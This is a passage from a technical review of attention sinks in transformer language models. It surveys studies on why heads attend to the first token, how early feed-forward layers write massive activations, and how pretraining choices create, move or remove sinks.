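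The researchers zeroed the sink's value vector after the model had stored the keys and values of the prompt, so the prompt's own positions had probably already used the original vector. Zeroing it from the start could have a larger effect.

Two results from other kinds of models support the no-op reading. *One Token Is Enough* adds a dedicated sink token to diffusion language models and finds that it improves them even when the token is a vector of zeros. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, studied models that process images and text with a causal mask. In ten of them, some image tokens develop massive activations in later layers. These tokens attend heavily to the sink at the start of the text. When the researchers blocked that attention, it moved to image tokens with value vectors 1.9 to 6.5 times as large, whose contributions overwrote what was in the residual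 stream. In nine of the ten models, this prevented the massive activations on 75% to 100% of the images. Attention to the sink had preserved the vector at those positions because the sink added little to it. This explanation doesn't depend on images, so it could well apply to text.

### Putting information into the sink

Yoo and colleagues argue that small sink values still matter, partly because removing single heads with strong sinks can hurt Qwen2.5-Omni, the video and audio model they studied. They also observe that a few entries in the sink's keys and values are much larger than the rest, but this doesn't show that the vectors carry information about the input. The text part of the model has a causal mask, so the value of a sink at the first position can't depend on the video, audio or question that follows.

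Yoo and colleagues tested whether giving the sink information from later tokens could improve accuracy. They relaxed the mask so that the sink could attend to those tokens from the layer where it forms to the second-to-last layer. The sink's outputs stayed nearly identical, which suggests that little new information reached it. Accuracy rose in all four comparisons, on two models and two benchmarks, but only by 0.09 to 0.25 percentage points. Yoo and colleagues attribute the gains to refining the shared bias, but gains this small could be due to chance.

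In another experiment, they rotated the head outputs at all other positions towards the sink's value while keeping their length. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three sets of questions, and attention to the sink fell. They suggest that attending to the sink was no longer necessary because the other positions already had its bias. This could also happen in a text-only model, since it requires only a constant direction, but they tested it only with video and audio.

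Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, had more success at putting information about the input into BOS, which normally carries none. While the model processes the prompt, they lift the causal mask for BOS in one layer so that it can attend to the whole prompt. Every other position keeps its usual mask, and the model generates its answer normally.

To check whether BOS now identified the prompt, they compared the BOS vector with the average vector of each of 500 prompts. The best match was the right prompt up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. Without the change, the BOS vector was nearly the same for every prompt.

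The method also helped on text-only tests. With step-by-step prompting, the average score on four of them rose from 56.2 to 60.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 68.0 to 70.8 in Gemma 3 12B. Part of Llama's gain only reverses a drop caused by the prompting. On a reading test, Llama scored 83.3% when asked for a direct answer, 78.6% with step-by-step prompting, and 84.0% with step-by-step prompting and the mask lifted.

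The benefit therefore extends to text, but only with the causal mask lifted. The experiment shows that later tokens can use information placed at BOS, not that unmodified models store any there. It also weakened the sink, reducing attention to BOS by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL but by only 2 in Llama. Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer for each model and test, while Yoo and colleagues started where the sink forms. If massive activations already dominate the vector there, new information would make little difference, which might explain why the two results differ so much.

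Sinks among image tokens are a separate case, because a vision encoder without a causal mask can fill them with information about the whole image before the language model starts. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) finds that putting these sinks at the front of the sequence works slightly better overall than putting them at the end, and attributes this to the causal mask, which lets more tokens attend to them when they come first. BOS in a text-only model has no direct counterpart to this advantage.

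### Sinks that tag part of a text

A sink in the middle of a text can pass on information without any change to the mask. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". Several tokens attend to the same sink, which adds the same vector to each of them. This vector tags them as a group, so later layers can find them.

They show how this could work with a two-layer causal model that averages the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 7, 3, [SEP], 4, 8, the answer is 6. Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x, -1)$, and the separator starts as $(0, -100)$. In the first layer, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors, so every number's score for the separator is 100. The highest score among the numbers is 8's score for itself, 8 × 8 + 1 = 65, so 4 and 8 give the separator almost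 all their attention. The head's value matrix turns the separator's vector into (0, 100), and adding this to the vectors for 4 and 8 gives (4, 99) and (8, 99).

The causal mask prevents 7 and 3 from attending to the separator. They attend only to each other and themselves. The second coordinate becomes 0 for 7, 3 and the separator. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to the tokens whose second coordinate is large and returns the average of 4 and 8.

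The separator's value is the same in every sequence, so the information that a number comes after the separator lies in which positions receive that value. The mechanism therefore still works in a text-only causal model, and this example depends on the mask. BOS can't mark off part of a text this way, because every position can attend to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their account applies to later sinks and that the earlier explanations are right about the first token.

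The proof shows that one particular setting of the weights can compute the average using this mechanism. They describe it as showing that averaging requires the mechanism, but other settings might compute the average without a sink.

In one layer 3 head of Phi-3 Medium, a trained language model, different tokens attend to two different sinks, and the head's outputs form two matching groups that are still visible in layer 17. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that later layers use the grouping. Two strong sinks with different value vectors produce such groups almost automatically, and a vector added to the residual stream stays there unless something removes it.

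Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways of removing half of the model's weights. Worked examples in an MMLU prompt helped the model more under the method that preserved the sinks than under the two that removed some of them, and under one of those two, extra examples didn't help at all. The model has to keep worked examples apart and could plausibly use such marks to do so, but the methods differ in much more than their effect on sinks. A more direct test would be to exchange the two sinks' values in Phi-3 and see whether later layers confuse the two groups.

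## Tracing how a trained model builds a sink

For a sink to form, one token needs a key that attracts queries from all over the text, and the model has to compute that key from a BOS token or an ordinary first word. In an early step towards explaining how, Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) sorts directions in the residual stream by how strongly they affect next-word predictions, and links sinks to the directions with the least effect. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, recount that the BOS token writes into this "dark subspace" and that its vector stays stable from layer to layer. That would explain how the residual stream can carry a very large signal without disturbing predictions, but not where the signal comes from.

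Later papers have traced the sink in Llama-style models to an early feed-forward network that writes massive activations at the first position. Normalization then makes that position's vector nearly the same for every text, and the key matrix turns this vector into a key that many queries point towards.

### How the model distinguishes the first position

Llama's rotary encoding makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, so it doesn't mark any token as the first. The causal mask does so indirectly, because the first token can attend only to itself. Each head's output there is the token's own value vector, while later positions get a weighted average of several. If "green" and "tea" have the values (3, 1) and (−1, 2), with lengths of 3.2 and 2.2, their even average is (1, 1.5), with a length of only 1.8. Averaging tends to shorten vectors and leave mostly what they have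 in common.

Kiya and colleagues tested the rotation and the mask separately, on texts without a BOS token. In one experiment, they rotated the first token's key as if it stood at a random later position. In another, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. The table gives the share of heads with a sink at each token, with a threshold of 0.3:

| Model | First token, unchanged | First token, key rotated | 16th token, unchanged | 16th token, attending only to itself |
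|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 93% | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 91% | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 3% | 15% | 4% | 15% |

Changing the key's rotation made little difference in most models, although the experiment left the queries' rotation unchanged. Self-attention made the 16th token a strong second sink in every model except Mistral.

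Rotary encoding helps explain the second result. It changes attention scores but not values, so a token that attends only to itself in every layer has the same residual stream at any position. The experiment therefore gives the word at position 16 the same vector it would have had at the first position, and the sink appears where that vector is. Mistral's weak result is consistent with this, because an ordinary first word rarely becomes a sink in that model.

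Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, also created a sink in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier ones. To find which property of the unmixed output matters for the sink, they measured how much each coordinate of the attention output varies between sequences of random tokens. The variance was far higher at the first position than at later ones.

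To test whether this matters, they let a later token attend normally but moved its attention output $o$ away from the average $\mu$:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

As $\lambda$ increased, the token became a dominant sink. Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ did not have this effect, so making the vector longer isn't enough to create a sink.

Li and colleagues call the cause a variance discrepancy. A feed-forward network processes one vector at a time, so it can't respond to how much that vector varies between texts, but it can respond to an unusual vector. High variance means that vectors at the first position tend to lie far from the average. This reading also covers BOS, whose vector doesn't vary between texts.

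Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, emphasise length instead. They call the mechanism the "P0-Sink Circuit", after position zero, and locate it in the first two layers. In a simplified model, all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine $\alpha$ with a common direction, and are otherwise random. If a position gives token $j$ the weight $p_j$, the expected squared length of its output is

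$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

The sum is 1 at the first position and smaller wherever attention is spread out. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the typical length is 1 at the first position, about 0.66 where attention is spread evenly over four tokens, and about 0.51 where it is spread evenly over 64.

Real models show the same decline, but it is gradual. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average length of the first layer's attention output is 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is 1.04 at the first token and 1.03 at the second. The first two tokens are therefore hard to tell apart by length alone, which fits Li and colleagues' failure to create a sink by scaling.

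The two accounts are similar despite their different terms. In the simplified model, averaged outputs gather around the common direction while the first token's output stays further from it, and Li and colleagues' variance measures much the same thing. Both papers attribute this difference to the causal mask and find that early feed-forward networks amplify it. Peng and colleagues found that after two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every text, even without a BOS token.

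### What the BOS token adds

A BOS token seems to let a model form the sink sooner. Peng and colleagues counted sinks with and without it, using a threshold of 0.3. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing BOS lowered the first position's sink rate from 90% to 79%. When they left the first two layers out of the count, the rate was 92% with BOS and 91% without it, so after two layers an ordinary first word is a sink about as often as BOS.

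Nearly all of Mistral's sinks disappeared without BOS, and they didn't return in later layers. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens can no longer attend to the first one, so the model learns to rely on BOS itself. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training otherwise identical models with and without a sliding window.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), however, conclude in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the sink in Llama belongs to the BOS token, not to the position. When they replaced BOS with a random uncommon word in Llama 3.2 1B, even the head that attended most to the first position gave it less than 0.05 on average. This is hard to reconcile with the 79% above for the same model.

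The choice of layer may explain some of the conflict. Ruscio and colleagues measure the strongest head within a single layer, and their figure for unmodified Mistral is only 0.27, although Peng and colleagues found that 87% of Mistral's heads exceed 0.3. This suggests that Ruscio and colleagues measured a layer where sinks are weak, perhaps one of the earliest, where removing BOS matters most. Their results also show a weaker effect of position. After they moved BOS to the ninth place in Llama, the ordinary token now in first place still received attention of 0.59 from the head that attended to it most.

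### How a feed-forward network writes the activations

Sun and colleagues, who put every vocabulary token in first place, also traced the next steps. In Llama-style models, the feed-forward network multiplies two transformed copies of its input $h$:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\operatorname{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,h)\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. When $z$ is large and positive, $\operatorname{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is almost equal to $z$, so the output is roughly a product of two linear functions of $h$ and grows with the square of the input.

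In the network that produces the massive activations of Llama 2 7B, the important rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ point in nearly the same direction. For a few output coordinates $k$, the formula then reduces to

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $s$ is a vector of length 1, the trigger direction, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. Sun and colleagues call this a "directional quadratic amplifier".

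Hidden vectors in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 coordinates, and normalization gives $h$ a length of 64, leaving aside the learned rescaling. Suppose $\lambda_k$ is 0.8. A token whose vector has a cosine of 0.9 with $s$ then gets about 2,650 in coordinate $k$, while a token with a cosine of 0.05 gets about 8. The first cosine is 18 times the second, but squaring makes the first output 324 times the second.

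All the affected coordinates share nearly the same direction $s$, so they become massive together and keep almost the same ratio to each other. For example, the entries of about 2,557 and −1,507 in Llama 2 7B would come from two constants with opposite signs.

Li and colleagues found much of this effect in a single hidden unit of the same network, unit 7890 in the model's second layer. Its gate and up weights are exceptionally large, and only the first token activates it strongly. Most of its output weights are close to zero, but a few are very large, including the one for coordinate 2533. The two papers thus describe the same step, but Li and colleagues look at the weights of a particular unit, while the other paper looks at the function the whole network computes.

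The first token must still align with $s$. Because it attends only to itself, the heads in a layer together apply one fixed matrix to it, whatever text follows. Sun and colleagues conclude that this matrix turns almost any token towards the trigger direction. The rare characters that don't develop massive activations have embeddings close to their random starting values, probably because training hardly ever updated them.

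The vectors for full stops and newlines can point in the same direction at later positions because these tokens attend mainly to themselves in the early layers. Sun and colleagues trace this self-attention to the tokens' embeddings, which nearly line up with the learned scale of the normalization step, making the normalized vectors unusually long.

### Whether a single layer is responsible

Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations emerge in one layer of each model. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, across several kinds of task and prompt lengths from about ten to over 1,000 tokens. It is also layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, but layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B v0.1.

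They give the normalization step before the feed-forward network a larger role than Sun and colleagues do. This step multiplies each coordinate of a token's vector by a learned scale. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector is more concentrated in coordinates with large scales, so it is much longer than other tokens' vectors when it enters the feed-forward network. Sun and colleagues fold the same scales into the network's weight matrices. The result is identical, so the two descriptions don't conflict.

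The papers also largely agree on where the activations start. Sun and colleagues locate the source in the seventh layer's feed-forward network in Qwen3 8B, and in those of the fourth and fifth layers in Qwen2.5 7B. The papers disagree on Llama 3.1 8B, where Shi and colleagues report layer 6 but Peng and colleagues find the amplified vector after two layers. Gu and colleagues likewise found an unusually long first-token vector from the second layer on in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Two papers may identify different layers if one looks for the first clear rise and the other for the largest amplification, but the earlier rise would still be there.

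Shi and colleagues also removed the feed-forward network from the emergence layer of Qwen3-4B. Massive activations still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. When they removed only the normalization before that network, the activations were smaller but persisted. The emergence layer is therefore the main source of massive activations in the intact model, but other layers can evidently produce large activations without its feed-forward network.

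Once the activations are in the residual stream, they last because later layers add little to them. Sun and colleagues found that these additions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the activations in the affected coordinates. If a vector has a length of 3,000, adding a perpendicular vector of length 30 turns it by only about 0.6 degrees.

### From massive activations to a high attention score

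Before the next attention layer, normalization divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by $\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}$, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the number of coordinates in the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, entries of 2,557 and −1,507 become about 55 and −32, and a typical entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The result is a sparse vector with only two large entries.

Learned scales then shrink the largest entries further. Li and colleagues measured the result in the third layer of Llama 2 7B, where the largest entry was 1.26 and the others averaged 0.005. Sun and colleagues found that tokens with quite different vectors before the amplifying network had cosine similarities close to 1 afterwards.

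The key matrix $W_K$ receives this sparse vector. If only coordinates $a$ and $b$ are large, the key is approximately

$$k \approx \tilde h_a\, w_a + \tilde h_b\, w_b$$

where $\tilde h_a$ and $\tilde h_b$ are the two normalized entries and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the matching columns of $W_K$. The key is therefore almost the same for every first word, before rotation. Sun and colleagues report that such keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space, which often has 128.

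Some information about the word can survive in at least some heads. Ruscio and colleagues varied the first token of otherwise identical prompts in Qwen2.5 3B and examined the heads that attended to it most. In two heads of layer 5, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the output's main direction. So "nearly constant" is an approximation, and a head can amplify the small differences that remain.

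A fixed key becomes a sink only if queries point towards it. Gu and colleagues separated the effects of length and angle by writing the score, before the division by $\sqrt d$, as

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\,\cos(q_i, k_j)$$

In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key vector is short, which by itself would make its attention scores smaller in magnitude, but its much larger cosine similarity with later queries more than compensates.

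For example, if a query has length 12, an ordinary key of length 15 with a cosine of −0.1 gives a dot product of −18, while a first-token key of length 5 with a cosine of 0.7 gives 42. In a head with 128 dimensions, dividing the gap of 60 by $\sqrt{128}$ gives 5.3, so the first token gets about 200 times the weight of the ordinary one.

Kiya and colleagues' rotation test shows that this alignment mostly survives rotary encoding, even though the encoding turns keys and queries by different amounts at different positions. One likely reason is that the encoding turns some pairs of coordinates very slowly, so an alignment in those pairs can survive over long distances.

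The alignment differs between heads. Sun and colleagues plotted queries and keys from one head with a sink and one without. In the head with a sink, ordinary queries lay closer to the sink's key than to other keys. In the other head, they were about equally far from the sink's key and the other keys. These plots reduce many dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so they illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

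Li and colleagues give more direct evidence from the third layer of Llama 2 7B. For each head, they compared the sink's key with the direction that the query matrix amplifies most. In heads where the two lined up closely, the dot product with the sink's key was positive for nearly every token. A shared component in the queries thus gives the first token a high score by default, but a better match elsewhere in the text can still score higher.

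These steps explain sinks that accompany massive activations, but models trained with different normalization can learn sinks without them.

### How late layers cancel the activations

Near the end of the model, one or a few layers write values into the same coordinates that are about equal in size and opposite in sign to those written earlier. Sun and colleagues find that in Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward network of the second-to-last layer does this. In Qwen3 8B it happens in the last two layers, and in Qwen2.5 14B it happens over four steps.

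A likely reason is that the model also has to predict the next token from the first position. If the massive activations remained, the final normalization would produce almost the same vector there whatever the first word was, so the prediction could hardly depend on that word.

Shi and colleagues seem to contradict this when they report that massive activations appear again in the last two layers. Their plots include the outputs of feed-forward networks as well as the residual stream. A network that cancels a value of 2,500 has to output about −2,500, which looks like a new massive activation until it is added to the stream. Shi and colleagues may have seen only these cancelling outputs, but they don't explain the final layers.

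*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies models in which most layers use linear attention, which has no softmax and takes less compute, and the rest use full attention. When full-attention layers are rare, the sink tokens have isolated spikes in activation just before each one. As full-attention layers become more common, the spikes merge into the long plateau seen in ordinary models. Other tokens have no such spikes. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the activations mainly serve the softmax layers.

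### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2's learned position vectors mark the first position, so the model can identify it without the causal mask. Its heads also add a learned constant, or bias, to every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows how the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, uses the position vectors and the query bias to build a sink.

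With a query $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$, the score for token $j$ includes the term

$$b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j)$$

which doesn't depend on the position that attends. If this term is large for the first token, every position gets a push towards it. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that it is indeed much larger for the first token than for others across the heads of layers 4 to 11.

The sink starts with the first position vector $p_1$. The first layer's feed-forward network (MLP) turns it into a signal, roughly $p_1 + \mathrm{MLP}(p_1)$, with massive activations in coordinates 138, 378 and 447. The key matrices map this signal to a direction close to the query bias. To check the approximation, Ran-Milo and colleagues compared it with the change the position vector actually makes to the network's output, and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 at the first position. When they included the first layer's attention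 and normalization, the median similarity fell to 0.76, so the formula simplifies what the full layer does.

They then changed one part at a time on 300 passages of ordinary language, maths and code, each 40 tokens long. The table gives the average attention from the second half of the text to the first token:

| Change | Attention to the first token | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
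| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 45% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 | 3% |
| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6% |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 | 99% |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 | 100% |
| Skip every feed-forward network | 0.283 | 50% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 18% |
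| Zero the key weights for the three massive coordinates | 0.367 | 65% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100% |

Evenly spread attention would give the first token about 0.034 here, so swapping the processed signals removes the sink almost completely. Swapping the raw vectors after the feed-forward network has run has no effect, because the network has already written the signal that later layers use. Which token comes first hardly matters either.

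The evidence for the query bias is weaker. Nearly half of the attention remains without it, and almost two thirds remains without the three key coordinates, so other parts of the model must contribute. Skipping every feed-forward network is also a drastic change that could weaken the sink for several reasons.

Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit explains sinks in all transformers. Llama has no query bias, and other studies have found sinks in models without feed-forward networks or without position encoding. So none of the three parts is necessary in general, although GPT-2 depends on all of them to some degree.

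In both GPT-2 and Llama, an early feed-forward network writes massive activations at the first position, and later heads turn them into keys that line up with most queries. The models differ in what marks the first position and in how the queries come to share a direction. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a model without query biases could get the same effect from a feature that is constant across tokens, which the query matrix would turn into a fixed vector. A method that removes sinks from GPT-2 by editing its query biases would not work on Llama, which has no query biases and whose sink depends on other weights.

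## Pretraining experiments that create, move or abolish sinks

To find out which features of training lead to sinks, researchers train models from scratch, change one thing at a time and count the sinks. Tracing a finished model shows only how it produces a sink.

Gu and colleagues ran the largest set of these experiments. Their standard model is a small Llama with 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. They trained it on 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They measured the sink rate as before, on 64-token texts without a BOS token and with a threshold of 0.3. After training, 18% of the heads had a sink at the first token. The rate in the released Llama models is over 90%, so some of these results may not carry over to larger models with far more training.

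### Training conditions

The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and kept growing afterwards. A lower learning rate, which makes each step smaller, delayed and weakened it. Gu and colleagues gave some of the slower runs extra steps to compensate:

| Learning rate | Steps | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23% | 3.79 |
| 0.0008 | 20,000 | 32% | 3.70 |
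| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 20,000 | 11% | 3.78 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 17% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 3% | 3.92 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6% | 3.67 |

The model in the last row has the lowest loss and the second-lowest sink rate, so a model of this size doesn't need many sinks to predict text well.

Sun and colleagues, who traced how Llama-style models produce massive activations, also trained 7-billion-parameter models of this kind from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Their standard model reached a perplexity of 10.1 and a sink rate of 46%. Very low learning rates worsened perplexity and lowered the sink rate, while training on twice as much text improved perplexity to 9.5 and raised the sink rate to 63%. They conclude that the sink rate is a good indicator of how well the optimization is going, but in one of their runs, which kept the learning rate high until the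 end of training, the sink rate rose to 57% even though perplexity worsened to 10.7.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, increases the sink rate up to a point. In the 60-million-parameter model, the sink rate was 15% without weight decay, 18% at the usual strength of 0.1 and 41% at 0.5. At a strength of 2 it fell to 6%, but the loss rose from 3.72 to 4.23, so the model was not learning well. In the 7-billion-parameter model, turning weight decay off lowered the sink rate from 46% to 34%.

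The amount of training text matters too. When Gu and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed but repeated the same 50 or 100 million tokens, the sink rate stayed below 1%. They attribute this to a lack of data rather than to overfitting. The two are hard to separate because the runs began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, which is when sinks normally form.

### Moving the sink to another token

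Most architectural choices made little difference to whether a sink formed. The table gives the results for different ways of encoding position:

| Position encoding | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3.81 |
| Fixed vector for each position | 33% | 3.74 |
| Learned vector for each position | 33% | 3.79 |
| Learned adjustment for distance | 36% | 5.45 |
| Fixed penalty for distance (ALiBi) | 21% | 3.71 |
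| Rotation (standard) | 18% | 3.73 |

In the model without position encoding, only the causal mask distinguishes the first token from the others, and this model forms a sink about as often as the standard one. This agrees with the experiments in which forcing a later token to attend only to itself made that token a sink. Changing the activation function in the feed-forward networks or using a single head per layer also had little effect on how often sinks formed.

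Changing the training data, by contrast, could move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the sink rate there rose to 27%. A random token carries no information about the text, so the first token evidently doesn't need to be informative to attract attention. When they randomized the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second, whose rate was 14%, and the first token's rate dropped to 2%. Randomizing only the second token left the sink at the first. It isn't obvious why randomizing both moves the sink to the second.

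They also put the same token in the first, second or third place of every sequence. Each time, the sink formed at that token in 69% to 74% of heads, and no other position they measured had a sink in more than 0.01% of heads. So although the causal mask gives the first position an advantage, a token that the model can recognize in every sequence attracts attention more strongly.

The loss also influences where the sink forms. Language models are normally trained to predict every token except the first. When the loss ignored the first five tokens, the sink formed at one of those five, but not always the first. With sliding-window attention, the sink stayed at the first token of the text. Positions too late in the text to attend to that token typically had no sink at the oldest token in their window, and models with small windows formed no sinks.

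### What a fixed BOS token does

Barbero and colleagues tested how a model comes to depend on a BOS token. To use computing time efficiently, developers usually join many documents and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so a piece can start in the middle of a document. A token can then attend to an unrelated earlier document unless developers mask that document.

They trained models with about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, varying the mask and the use of BOS:

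| Mask | BOS in training | Test input | Sink rate at first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Text | 65% | 2.70 |
| Ordinary | Always first | BOS and text | 91% | 2.69 |
| Ordinary | Always first | Text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Between documents | None | Text | 28% | 2.67 |
| Between documents | Before each document | BOS and text | 83% | 2.67 |
| Between documents | Before each document | Text | 50% | 2.68 |
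| Between documents | Always first | BOS and text | 91% | 2.67 |
| Between documents | Always first | Text | 0% | 7.78 |

A rise in loss from 2.69 to 7.56 means a rise in perplexity from about 15 to 1,900. Llama 2 collapsed similarly after its first tokens left the cache. The models trained without BOS reached almost the same loss with far fewer sinks, so the model whose loss rose needed BOS because it had learned to rely on it.

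Putting BOS before each document didn't create this dependence, probably because many training sequences started mid-document and the model also had to learn to use an ordinary first token as a sink. A model trained with BOS at the start of every sequence doesn't have to learn this.

Always placing BOS first during pretraining may help explain why Mistral loses nearly all its sinks without BOS. Peng and colleagues attributed the loss to Mistral's sliding window, but Barbero and colleagues produced the same loss without a sliding window, just by fixing BOS in first place. This is only partial evidence, since it doesn't show how Mistral's developers arranged its training data.

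### Short and long training texts

In another set of runs, Barbero and colleagues varied the length of the training sequences while keeping the total training data at 5 billion tokens. Models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and the sink rate generally rose with length until it levelled off. All the models reached similar losses. The researchers expected this pattern because they think sinks keep a model from mixing information too much, a greater danger in long texts.

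Sun and colleagues found something different in their 7-billion-parameter models. They controlled length by choosing which positions counted towards the loss:

| Positions that count | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1% | 7,193 |
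| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 6% | 30,634 |

Changing the maximum length had little effect on sinks, but excluding the early positions from the loss removed most of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. A head that needs only nearby words can put its spare attention on the first token instead of the tokens in between.

The two studies used different sequence lengths, and 128 tokens may be too short for sinks to be useful. The smaller models also trained on a twentieth as much text. Their sink rates were still rising, so short sequences might delay sinks rather than prevent them. The last three rows are harder to reconcile with the idea that long contexts make sinks necessary, because those models made predictions only from long contexts and had the fewest sinks.

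Sinks at later positions could also explain those rows. When the loss ignored the first five tokens in the small models, the sink could form at any of the five. If the loss ignores a thousand tokens, the sink could presumably form at any of the thousand, and counting sinks only at the first token would miss most of them. The huge activations in two of the three models suggest that some tokens there still had unusual vectors. Counting sinks at every position would show whether this explanation is right.

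### Sinks without massive activations

In released Llama models, massive activations give the first token its nearly constant key. Sun and colleagues tested whether a sink needs them by changing the normalization. In the standard design, the model normalizes the input to each attention layer and feed-forward network but not the output, so nothing prevents a network from adding an enormous value to the residual stream. They tried three alternatives:

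| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only (standard) | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Inputs and outputs | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| Outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| S-shaped function on each coordinate | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |

Massive activations shrank by a factor of 7 to 40, but the sinks remained. The S-shaped function limits each coordinate separately, so a few huge entries can't suppress the others as they do in ordinary normalization. The model with this function had the most sinks of the four. So massive activations are one way to make a key that attracts attention, and models learn other ways when they aren't available.

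The feed-forward network that writes massive activations isn't essential either. A model with each feed-forward network replaced by an extra attention layer still had a sink rate of 74% and a largest activation of 637. The activations built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

The size of each head affected the sinks themselves more. With 32 heads per layer, the sink rate rose from 4% with 8-dimensional queries and keys to 46% with 128-dimensional ones. Small heads also weaken the whole model, so the researchers repeated the test with the total size of the heads held constant. The rate was 11% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions and 52% with 16 heads of 256. They suggest that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the others. In a head with only 8, a direction reserved for the sink takes up a larger share of the space needed for comparing words.

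### Giving heads a key with no value

If heads attend to the first token because its value vector is small, a better option would be a key whose value is exactly zero. Gu and colleagues gave each head a learned key $k^*$ of this kind. It isn't attached to any token. The weights on real tokens become

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\exp(q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt d) + \sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}$$

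and the head's output is the weighted sum of the real tokens' values, as usual. If a query matches $k^*$ closely, the extra term dominates the denominator and the output is close to zero. They compared this with three other additions:

| Addition | Sink rate at the addition | Sink rate at first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% | 3.73 |
| Learned token before every text | 74% | 0% | 3.72 |
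| Learned key and learned value in each head | 73% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key with zero value in each head | 73% | 0% | 3.72 |
| Learned value in each head, no key | – | 18% | 3.73 |

The key with zero value completely replaced the first token as the sink, and the model predicted text just as well. This is strong evidence that, in these small models, heads attend to the first token mainly as a way to add nothing. Many more heads had a sink with this key, probably because a ready-made key is easier to use than one the model must build from an ordinary word.

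The last row tests whether heads use the sink to add a useful constant bias, meaning the same vector everywhere. If they did, a learned vector that the model adds directly should have made the sink unnecessary, but it had almost no effect on the sink. The comparison is imperfect because the learned vector has the same strength at every position, while a head can vary how much of the sink's value it adds.

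Gu and colleagues then kept the learned key but gave it a fixed nonzero value, pointing along a single coordinate. When the value had a length of 1, the key was still the sink in 70% of heads. This fell to 44% at a length of 5 and 1.5% at a length of 20, where the first token had become a sink again in 26% of heads. The loss stayed within 0.01 throughout. Heads stopped using the extra key as a sink once attending to it meant adding a large vector, as expected under the no-op reading.

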